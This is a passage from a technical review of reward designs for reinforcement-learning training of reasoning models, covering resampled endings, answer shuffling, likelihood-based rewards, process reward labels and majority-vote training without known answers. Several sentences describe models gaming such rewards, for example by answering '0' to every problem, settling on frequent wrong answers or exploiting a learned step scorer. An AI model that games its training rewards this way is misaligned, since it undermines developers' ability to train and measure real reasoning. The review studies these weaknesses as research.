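| MATH-500, vote | 82.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K, average | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| AMC 2023, average | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AMC 2023, vote | 60.8% | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| AIME 2024, average | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, average | 24.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, vote | 60.8% | 59.8% | 63.4% |

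RLTR improved the accuracy of the vote more consistently than it improved average accuracy. Some of the differences are small. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of 76.8% for RLVR on MATH-500, which would leave RLTR only 0.2 points ahead. The abstract also reports a gain of 3.6 points on MATH-500 for a vote over 64 samples, but the results show a gain of 2.0 points for 64 samples and 3.6 for 16.

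The Llama model's average accuracy was five points lower with RLTR than with RLVR. It may have learned too little from the reward about finishing its own solutions. As with unreplaced endings in double rollouts, the receiver's result provides no useful training signal, on average, for the tokens after the cut. Those tokens get a useful signal only from the reward for the original answer, which has a tenth of the weight. But raising that weight to 1.0 left the Qwen model's average at 77.0%, so this cannot be a general problem.

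The choice of receiver made a difference. With Llama-3.2-3B as the receiver, the Qwen model averaged 74.0% on MATH-500, below ordinary RLVR, and its vote score was 82.0%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the receiver, the same model scored 77.6% and 82.8%. The benefit therefore did not extend to a receiver from another model family, where evidence matters most for an argument based on transferable reasoning. Lee and colleagues also did not run the obvious control, in which the 7-billion-parameter model continues its own prefixes, so we can't tell how much the second model adds to ordinary resampling.

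A weaker receiver might encourage the model to write out steps it would otherwise skip, but it might also penalize sound reasoning that is too advanced for the receiver to finish. If the prefix already contains a guessed answer, the receiver can copy it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues avoid the copying problem by deleting the answer from the reasoning before a second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads it. GPT-4o-mini answers once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. The reward is 1 if the two answers match, which suggests that the reasoning contains enough information by itself. Adding this reward to the accuracy reward made the reasoning more self-contained with little change in accuracy. The improvement remained when they also deleted restatements of the question, so the trained model had not merely learned to copy the question into its reasoning.

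RLTR adds relatively little computation because the receiver is small and writes only one continuation. Lee and colleagues estimate 7% more arithmetic operations per training step. The added time could be more than 7%, because sampling often takes most of the time even though, by their count, it accounts for only 15% of the operations in RLVR. RLTR reached 76.8% on MATH-500 after 60 steps, while RLVR reached 76.2% after 100 steps and used 56% more operations in total.

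### Shuffling the answer options

Answer-consistent RL (ACRE), described in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), keeps all of the reasoning but shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question. It then gives the model its original reasoning and asks for a new answer. Sound reasoning should lead to the same option wherever that option appears in the list.

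They add a consistency bonus to the usual reward. The totals below use their best settings and leave out rewards for format and length.

| Original answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

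A correct answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1, so the bonus does little to discourage lucky guesses. It has a much larger effect on a wrong answer that becomes correct. This may suit the errors that Huang, Huang and colleagues found in Video-R1-7B, another model trained with reinforcement learning. On MMVU, a test of reasoning about videos, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer.

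Accuracy on MMVU was 65.6% with a bonus of 0.3 for repeating a wrong answer, compared with 64.3% without the bonus and 62.9% with a bonus of 0.5. Rewarding a repeated wrong answer seems counterproductive, but Huang, Huang and colleagues suggest that a moderate bonus stabilizes learning. The differences are small, and the researchers chose the setting on a benchmark they also used to report their results.

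They took a model that had learned from worked examples, trained it further with ordinary GRPO, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each final answer followed from the reasoning. On MathVista, a set of maths questions with images, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4%, but the share of answers that followed from their reasoning fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. Human experts saw a similar fall, from 88% to 82%, though in a sample of only 50 questions. On MMVU, the share fell from 82.3% to 79.7%, and accuracy also fell slightly, from 61.3% to 60.8%. The evidence that GRPO raises accuracy while weakening the link between reasoning and answer therefore comes mainly from MathVista.

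GRPO had the opposite effect on the shuffling test, raising the share of MMVU answers that stayed the same from 31.4% to 49.8%. The two tests measure different things. If the reasoning ends with "the answer is (C)", a model that follows it literally will choose C again after the shuffle, even though C is now a different option. That answer would count as consistent under the judge but not under the shuffling test. Worked examples often end this way, which probably explains the low starting score.

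ACRE raised the share of unchanged answers on MMVU to 74.6% and the match between reasoning and answer on MathVista to 87.5%. Its average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than GRPO's on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher on two maths benchmarks. In a separate run on video questions alone, training took 5.6 GPU-hours instead of 4.5. The increase was limited because the model had to write only a new answer for the second test.

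### Reading off the probability of the correct answer

Once the reasoning is complete, the model's own token probabilities show how likely the correct answer is, so there is no need to sample answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use these probabilities in a method called VeriFree. The model samples only the reasoning, the software appends the reference answer (the correct answer as written in the dataset), and the model computes how likely it would have been to write that answer:

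reward = probability of the reference answer, given the question and the reasoning

VeriFree computes the probability that the model gives the correct answer after its reasoning. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of their probabilities. If only one wording is correct, it equals the average 0/1 reward over infinitely many sampled answers. Suppose a model has worked through Henry's trip but hasn't yet stated the answer, and it gives "25" a probability of 0.875. Eight sampled answers would estimate that value with a typical error of 0.12, while VeriFree computes it exactly in one pass.

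This method removes the luck in the final answer but not in the reasoning before it. If the chain of thought ends with an unsupported "so it must be 25", the probability of 25 will be close to 1. The method is like a double rollout cut after 100% of the reasoning, and double rollouts cut at 99% were already little better than GRPO.

VeriFree's main advantage is that it can train models on subjects such as law or chemistry without a verifier. Zhou and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many fields and compared the results with training that used a second language model as the verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier. For smaller models, the two methods gave almost equal results.

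The equivalence with sampling no longer holds when several wordings are correct. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5". After one chain of thought, the model writes "8/5" with a probability of 0.3 and "1.6" with a probability of 0.65. This chain of thought leads to a correct answer 95% of the time but gets a reward of only 0.3. Another leads to "8/5" half the time and to wrong answers otherwise, and gets 0.5, so training would favour it over the first even though it is worse. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of maths problems, scores improved slightly. Answers in words can vary far more, so the problem may be larger outside maths.

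Long answers cause a related problem, because the product of many probabilities becomes tiny. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the token probabilities. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. A synonym for one word therefore lowers the average much less than it lowers the product.

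Averaging helped a lot in the RLPR experiments. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science and maths questions, before training. Training on average probabilities raised its score to 55.4%, while a reward based on the likelihood of the whole answer lowered it to 33.5%. Across seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for RLVR with a rule-based verifier and 49.4% for VeriFree.

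An average of token probabilities is not the probability of a correct answer. If nine tokens in a ten-token answer each have a probability of 0.99 and the token that determines whether the answer is correct has a probability of 0.01, the average is 0.89, although the model would almost never write the correct answer. *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, one of several later methods described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), addresses this by giving more weight to tokens whose probability varies most between rollouts.

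RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, so that the model is rewarded only for what its reasoning adds. The subtracted score is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so GRPO would remove it anyway by subtracting the group mean. Under GRPO, the step matters only because RLPR also raises negative results to zero.

Another solution is to use the logarithm of the probability, which remains usable for long answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses it to distinguish between responses that a verifier would score equally. But the logarithm changes what the model learns. Suppose one way of reasoning gives the correct answer a probability of 1 half the time and 0.0001 otherwise, while another always gives it 0.3. The first is right more often, 50% against 30%, but its average log-probability is lower, −4.6 against −1.2. Training on log-probability would favour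 the second because it never gives the correct answer a very low probability.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found results that fit this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with several rewards. With greedy decoding, the model scored 43.3% after training on log-probability and 44.2% on probability. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the scores were 34.7% and 41.4%.

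On long mathematical proofs, the same model learned almost nothing from the probability reward, because its chance of reproducing a reference proof exactly was close to zero. The log-probability reward did improve its predictions of the proofs, but the average chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The model did no better than when it was trained to write the proof without reasoning first. Preventing the chain of thought from shrinking made performance worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a long answer may let the model work out the problem internally as it writes, but they have no complete explanation.

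## What resampled endings do and do not show about the reasoning

Double rollouts reward a chain of thought when new endings from its prefix usually reach the correct answer. This is easy to justify if the only aim is to raise the pass rate. Qian and colleagues also treat the average result of the endings as an estimate of the quality of the reasoning. This further inference can fail even when every new ending reaches the correct answer.

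### Step labels made from new endings

Much of the evidence comes from work on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its answer. Training one requires many steps labeled right or wrong. Human labeling is expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation. They sample several continuations from each step, then either count the step as correct if any continuation reaches the correct answer or score it by the share of continuations that do. That share estimates the prefix value.

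*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of labels. It tests the models trained on each with *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of human-checked solutions in which a model must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The last column gives accuracy when each model picks the best of eight complete solutions.

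| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo labels were the worst of the three for finding errors and marginally the best for picking solutions, although a plain majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three. Zhang and colleagues explain that the continuations predict whether a solution will succeed, not whether the current step is right. The comparison with the judge is cleaner because both methods labelled the same solutions.

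Solutions with correct answers are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is hard. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions from GSM8K contain one, compared with 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the benchmark's four sets. A process reward model trained on a public set of Monte Carlo labels found the error in only 3.8% of such cases, averaged over the four sets. The same model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

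Those figures measure trained models. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, checked the labels themselves against human ones. They had seven models write the continuations, and the labels were right between 61% and 67% of the time. A general model with 32 billion parameters (63.1%) did no better than a maths model with 1.5 billion (65.5%).

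The mistakes went in both directions, because a model sometimes failed after a correct step and sometimes recovered from a wrong one. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, and the solution treats 481 as prime. A continuation can still notice that 481 = 13 × 37 and reach the correct answer, 40. A process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels gave the false step 88.9 out of 100. Xie and colleagues then used a second model to discard any success that depended on explicitly correcting the step being labeled. Training on the filtered labels cut the false step's score to 42.6. The filtered labels were still only 67% to 71% accurate, so explicit repair accounts for only some of the errors.

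These error rates don't carry over directly to double rollouts, because Xie and colleagues counted a step as correct if any one of eight continuations succeeded. A step with a prefix value of 5% would pass that test 34% of the time, but its average reward under double rollouts would be 0.05. Averaging doesn't seem to fix the problem, though. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the share of continuations that succeeded, the average F1 was 40.2, the same as with the any-success rule.

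Requiring more successes before counting a step as correct made their results worse, which suggests that many sound steps on hard problems have low prefix values. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), by contrast, finds that steps labelled correct from very few successes behave like mislabelled ones. Both findings could hold if low-value steps include both sound steps in solutions that are hard to finish and wrong steps that the model occasionally corrects.

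### How often models recover from a flawed prefix

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often carried the error through to the end of their thinking and then wrote the correct answer. They did this in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and 41% to 59% of MATH-500 problems. In one case the thinking concluded with $20, but the written answer was $18, which was correct. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error openly, in 82% of cases on MATH-500.

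The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply ignoring the flawed reasoning and solving the problem again. Whatever the mechanism, resampling from a prefix with such an error would still give it a high value.

Models may recover more easily from planted errors than from their own. When no errors were planted, at most 1.9% of responses combined a wrong conclusion in the thinking with a correct answer. Phan and colleagues call this the recovery rate, but it is a share of all responses, most of which contained no error to recover from. Among responses whose thinking ended in a wrong conclusion, the highest rate was about 11% (1.9 out of 17.5), still far below the rates for planted errors.

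Early mistakes may affect stronger models less. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), starting from an incorrect first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%. The one exception was Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose accuracy did not fall, so that model's prefix value barely reflects an error in the first step.

If only the answer matters, training doesn't need to penalize an error that the model reliably corrects. But that is a weak reason to use prefix value to grade reasoning, because training can then reinforce the error along with the correction.

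### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

A prefix can also have a high value without having helped much, if the model would probably have solved the problem from scratch. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.74, the average that Qian and colleagues found for short, correct rollouts on hard problems. The prefix has added four percentage points if a fresh attempt succeeds 70% of the time, but 64 points if a fresh attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. The larger gain would easily show up in eight continuations and eight fresh attempts, but confirming the smaller one would take about 1,000 of each.

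The fresh attempt also needs as many tokens as the prefix and continuation combined. A continuation from a 2,000-token prefix benefits from those tokens as well as its own, so comparing it with a short fresh attempt would attribute the effect of more computation to the prefix. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran this control on 89 MATH problems with two small open models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, for 178 problem-model pairs.

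For each pair, Bulut generated one long response and cut it at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens. From each cut, the model wrote at least four continuations, with 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. Bulut also measured how often the model succeeded from an empty prefix with 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The comparison is:

gain over restart = success rate from the prefix − success rate of a restart with the same total tokens

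For example, a cut at 2,000 tokens was compared with a restart of 3,024 tokens. A problem counted as solved from a given point if at least 75% of attempts from there succeeded. The prefix itself counted as making the difference only if attempts continuing from it had a success rate at least 50 percentage points higher than the matching restart, on a problem that a restart with 4,096 tokens did not solve.

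| Result | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved from a prefix of 16 tokens or fewer | 17 | 26 |
| Solved by a restart with 4,096 tokens | 33 | 4 |
| Solved only from the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Solved from a prefix, but without the required gain | 2 | 3 |
| Not solved from any cut | 29 | 55 |
| Solved because of the prefix | 0 | 1 |

Only one of the 178 pairs met the standard. Before adding this control, Bulut had seen what looked like breakthroughs partway through Ministral-3's responses. With 4,096 tokens for each continuation, the model could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the response. The apparent breakthroughs marked the point where the rest of the solution became short enough to fit into 1,024 tokens.

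The count of one in 178 understates how useful prefixes are. In 84 pairs, no cut led to a solution, so there was no success to explain, and the rules excluded the eight pairs solved only from the last cut. Bulut examined 13 Ministral-3 responses that first reached the 75% threshold at their last cut. Nine allowed an exact comparison at equal tokens, and the prefix beat the restart in all nine, with a median gain of 31 points. But the largest restart tested reached 75% on 11 of the 13 problems and matched the prefix's success rate on nine. The earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens and rarely made an otherwise unreachable solution possible.

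Extra tokens helped Ministral-3 much more than Gemma-4. Among the problems in the main batch that were not solved almost immediately, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 stayed between 10% and 12%. Both are small, compressed models, tested on one kind of problem with one original response per pair, so a large reasoning model might produce more prefixes that matter.

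### What comparing rollouts for the same prompt removes

GRPO already handles part of this problem because it compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so an easy prompt doesn't favor one of its rollouts over another. Suppose two prefixes have values of 0.9 and 0.7 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.6. Subtracting the pass rate leaves gains of 0.3 and 0.1, but the difference between them is still 0.2, so their advantages don't change.

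Bulut shows how much such a comparison can matter. A classifier that read a model's internal state after the first four tokens seemed to predict which responses would be correct. It ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 85% of the time when the two could come from different problems. When both came from the same problem, it did so 49.6% of the time, no better than chance, because it had detected which problems were easy rather than which responses would be correct.

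Comparing rollouts within a prompt does not remove the effect of the token budget, because rollouts for the same prompt have different lengths. In double rollouts on maths problems, the prefix and continuation together can be at most 1,000 tokens longer than the original chain, so a 3,000-token chain has a total limit of 4,000 tokens and a 15,000-token chain has a limit of 16,000.

Suppose both prefixes have a value of 0.75, and restarts succeed 30% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 70% with 16,000. The shorter prefix has a gain of 0.45 and the longer one a gain of 0.05, yet GRPO gives them the same advantage. No single pass rate for the prompt can correct this, because each length needs its own restart rate.

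If the model will always be allowed 16,000 tokens, equal rewards are reasonable, since both prefixes lead to the correct answer equally often. They are misleading only as a measure of how much the reasoning achieved. The cap is unlikely to explain the 74% figure, because Qian and colleagues used it only in training, not in the study that produced that figure.

### Where the cut falls

Resampling from a cut near the start of a response mostly measures how hard the problem is for the model, because the model has written little that could help or hinder it. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured this for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 131 questions from MATH-500, in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. The model answered correctly 50.3% of the time from the question alone. Starting with the first 30% of a correct response raised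 this to 70.3%. Starting with the first 30% of an incorrect response lowered it to 38.3%, which is still a substantial chance of success.

Continuations from an early cut also can't reveal mistakes that the original response makes after it. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) samples 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced cuts in failed responses by Qwen3-4B to 2026 AIME problems. In the examples shown, continuations from the early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at a later cut and stayed low. The same failed response would get a high reward if cut before the drop and a low one if cut after it.

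If the reasoning is cut late, the model may repeat an answer already in the prefix. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models complete solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted parts of them. When the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, corrupting the last third lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had relied mainly on the stated answer.

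Garcia then put a wrong answer after correct working. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for a model with 14 billion parameters and about 1% for one with 32 billion, so larger models may be much less prone to this. The test also differs from double rollouts, in which a model resumes its own unfinished thinking.

The answer can appear before the 90% cut, because a model can state an answer halfway through its chain of thought and spend the rest checking it. If a rollout on Henry's trip contains the guess "it must be 25" 60% of the way through, the prefix includes that guess, and all eight continuations may repeat it. If they do, the rollout gets a reward of 1.0 for the kind of luck that resampling is meant to expose. Cutting just before the answer first appears would avoid this but would take more compute.

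### Prefix values change as the model learns

A prefix value measures what the current model can do with a piece of text, so it can rise even when the text hasn't improved. Kim and colleagues trained their model to continue from the beginnings of its own rare failures on problems it nearly always solved. After this training, starting with 30% of an incorrect response lowered the model's accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 before. Starting with 30% of a correct response raised it by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 before.

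The gap in success rate between correct and incorrect beginnings therefore shrank from 32.0 points to 18.6. As a model gets better at recovering from errors, its prefix values may separate good reasoning from bad less clearly. But each model continued from its own responses, so part of the change could have come from a difference in the kinds of failures that remained after training.

Double rollouts keep the values up to date by sampling new continuations from the current model at every step, whereas stored prefixes and step labels can become outdated as the model changes. When Kim and colleagues kept training on the original prefixes, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks never passed its earlier peak of 44.5%. Replacing them with failures from the updated model raised it to 45.0%, a small gain from a single run.

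### Stable wrong answers

Endings can also agree because the prefix firmly states a wrong result. If nine in ten continuations of a rollout on Henry's trip accept the answer 40 and the tenth corrects it to 25, rewarding the share of correct endings would give 0.1, while rewarding the share that agree would give about 0.9. Self-Consistency Sampling has the same weakness.

Checking against the correct answer catches the error here only because 40 is wrong. If the prefix had stated 25 just as firmly and with no better reasoning, both kinds of reward would be high.

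### What a better test would record

A more informative test would record the gain over a restart as well as the prefix value. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes a related adjustment to step labels by dividing the prefix value by the model's pass rate on the problem and capping the result at 1. This makes labels from strong and weak models more comparable, but it doesn't measure the gain. A prefix value of 0.74 would become 1 whether the pass rate was 0.70 or 0.10, whereas subtracting the pass rate would give gains of 0.04 and 0.64.

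In GRPO, a rough restart rate would need no extra sampling, because every rollout for a prompt is already a fresh start. Suppose a double rollout has a total budget of 5,000 tokens, and two of the other 15 rollouts in its group reached the correct answer within 5,000 tokens. The restart rate is then about 0.13, so a prefix value of 0.75 is a gain of 0.62 over restarting. With so few samples, the typical error in the gain would be about 0.18, which is small enough to tell large gains from small ones.

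This still would not show whether the steps are sound. A lucky guess stated early on a hard problem would produce one of the largest gains, because the model rarely finds the answer from scratch but can easily copy it from the prefix. Someone or something has to read the reasoning to detect such a guess.

Combining that check with resampling seems to work better than resampling alone. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left only about 40% of the solutions, but a process reward model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) similarly reports that checking both the steps and the outcome gave better precision than checking either alone.

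Such checks still miss many errors. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released, trained on a larger filtered set, found the error in only 53.9% of flawed solutions with correct answers. If it were used as a reward, the model being trained could also learn to exploit it, which is one reason Qian and colleagues avoided learned step scores. Researchers could instead have people or a judge check the steps in a sample of highly rewarded rollouts during training, without using the results in the reward.

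## Rewarding agreement when no correct answer is known

Counting correct endings requires a known correct answer, and for many questions nobody has one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect this shortage of answers to get worse, because once models match human experts in a field, few people can reliably say which answers are right. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, name clinical diagnosis and aerospace engineering as fields where correct answers are already hard to collect. Training without known answers would also let a developer adapt a model to the exact questions it has to solve.

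An agreement reward fills the gap by comparing each rollout's final answer with those of the model's other rollouts.

### Training on the majority answer

Agreement between a model's answers was first used to make training data. The method in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) samples several chains of thought per question, keeps every chain that reached the most common answer, and fine-tunes the model on those. Self-consistency preference optimization, a 2024 method summarized in *Semantic Voting* (2025), pairs responses that gave the most common answer with responses that gave the least common one, and trains the model to prefer the former.

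Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, moved the vote into reinforcement learning, as Shafayat and colleagues also did. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on a benchmark's own questions without showing it the answers. Each step works as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses to each question from the current model.
2. Extract the final answers and take the most common one as the majority label.
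3. Keep 32 of the 64 responses for training.
4. Give each of these a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority label, and 0 otherwise.
5. Calculate the GRPO advantages and update the model.
6. Start again with the updated model, which produces new labels.

If 26 of the 64 responses on Henry's trip answer 25, 20 answer 40, and the rest are scattered, the label is 25. If 13 of the 32 retained responses match the label, each of those gets an advantage of +1.21 and each of the others gets −0.83. The update is the same as it would be if the correct answer were known.

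### Early results

Zuo and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four benchmarks and then measured average accuracy on the same questions. One of the benchmarks, GPQA, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
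| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains in maths were large, although the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 amounts to about eight problems out of 30. On GPQA, the gains were small, and one model got worse. Training on one benchmark also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others, so the model had done more than settle on answers to the questions it trained on.

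The labels were often wrong. On AIME 2024, the vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right for only 37% of problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards still matched what the correct answers would have given, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong label and so scored 0 either way. But on a problem with a wrong label, the only responses that score 1 are wrong ones.

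Later work confirmed that the method can raise scores but found smaller gains for some models. Bai and colleagues applied it to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has already learned to follow prompts and formats. Its MATH-500 score rose 7.2 points, from 70.4% to 77.6%, while the base version had gained 20 points to reach 80.5%. The two versions finished with similar scores, so the base model may have gained much of its 20 points by learning what instruction tuning also teaches. Longer training can make the scores fall again, as He and colleagues found.

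Bai and colleagues also had the model reword each question and added a vote across the responses to all versions. With this method, the instruction-tuned model reached 79.4%. Qwen3-4B reached 90.3%, compared with 85.0% under the ordinary method. The reworded questions also gave the models more to train on, which may account for some of the difference. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes other successors that give partial credit to several answers or penalize low-confidence responses.

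### Other ways to measure agreement

A vote treats an answer with 51% support like one with 99%, and an answer that narrowly loses like one that appears once. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this loss of information its main objection to majority labels. A simple alternative is to reward each rollout with its agreement share. If k of the n samples for a question give the same answer, including the rollout itself:

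reward = k / n

Suppose 16 rollouts on Henry's trip split into eight for 25, five for 40, and three different answers with one rollout each.

| Answer | Rollouts | Majority reward | GRPO advantage | Agreement share | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 8 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.50 | +0.85 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.31 | −0.28 |
| Each of the others | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.06 | −1.80 |

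The agreement share mainly penalizes isolated answers and penalizes the runner-up less. If the vote were closer, with six rollouts answering 25, five answering 40 and five giving isolated answers, both 25 and 40 would receive a positive advantage.

With many samples, k/n is close to p(a), the probability that the model gives answer a. The average reward is therefore close to the sum of p(a)² over all answers, which is also the chance that two independent responses agree. This sum reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

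Entropy-Minimized Policy Optimization, or EMPO, extends the agreement share to answers that differ in wording. The method, introduced in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), first groups responses whose answers mean the same thing:

reward = number of rollouts in the same group / total number of rollouts

With exact matching, "8/5" and "1.6" would split the vote, and two sentences giving the same explanation would almost never match. Grouping equivalent answers makes the reward usable outside maths and multiple choice. The paper warns that a model could exploit the reward by becoming confident in frequent but wrong answers without reasoning carefully.

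Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, look at the reasoning as well as the final answer. They note that a model could satisfy a vote by answering "0" to every maths problem. Their method, CoVo, divides each chain of thought into T states, one at the start of each step. At every state, it uses the model's token probabilities to measure which of the answers sampled for that question is currently closest, meaning the one the model would be most likely to write. Two numbers summarize the result:

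consistency = share of the T states at which the rollout's own answer is closest

volatility = position of the last state at which another answer is closest, divided by T

Suppose a chain of thought has ten states, numbered from 0, and all except states 1 and 3 are closest to the chain's own answer. Its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3. On MATH and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that correct responses tended to settle on their answer early, while incorrect ones switched between answers for longer.

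CoVo then gives all G rollouts with the same answer a joint reward. It turns each rollout into an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility:

reward = length of the sum of the G arrows / G

A separate curiosity bonus encourages less predictable steps, so the samples stay varied enough to compare. Dividing by G keeps an answer from scoring higher just because more rollouts share it. For example, a single rollout with a consistency of 0.9 would outscore nine rollouts that share another answer and have a consistency of 0.6.

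CoVo mostly rewards average consistency, and its formula penalizes volatility much less than its description implies. Volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between rollouts in a group. If every rollout becomes more volatile by the same amount, all the arrows turn together and the length of their sum doesn't change. A rollout whose answer no other rollout shares gets its consistency as the reward, however late it settled on that answer. Because volatility is never more than 1, differences in it can lower the reward by at most 12% when the rollouts are equally consistent.

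CoVo performed about as well as training with correct answers. With CoVo, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.0% to 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2%, up from 65.4% for the untrained model with worked examples in its prompt. These gains were smaller than the largest in the TTRL experiments, but the models were already instruction-tuned and did not train on the test questions.

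### What the reward does to the model's answers

He and colleagues worked out mathematically where an agreement reward leads. They start from a common training objective:

average reward − β × distance from a reference model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. For a fixed reward, the best possible model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

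With a majority label, the reward is 1 for responses that match it and 0 for the rest. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the new probability is:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing this by 1 minus itself gives a simpler rule, in which the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β):

new p / (1 − new p) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Suppose the majority answer starts at 40% and β is 1. Its odds are 0.67, and each update multiplies them by 2.72, so its probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. If the other answers are scattered, an answer can win with only 15%, and the same updates raise it to 32%, 57% and 78%. A smaller β makes each jump larger. With β = 0.1, one ideal update would take the first answer from 40% to 99.99%.

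The calculation doesn't use correctness, so a wrong majority answer becomes more common just as fast as a right one would. The update also leaves the proportions among responses with the same answer unchanged, so it doesn't favour good reasoning over bad reasoning when both reach the majority answer.

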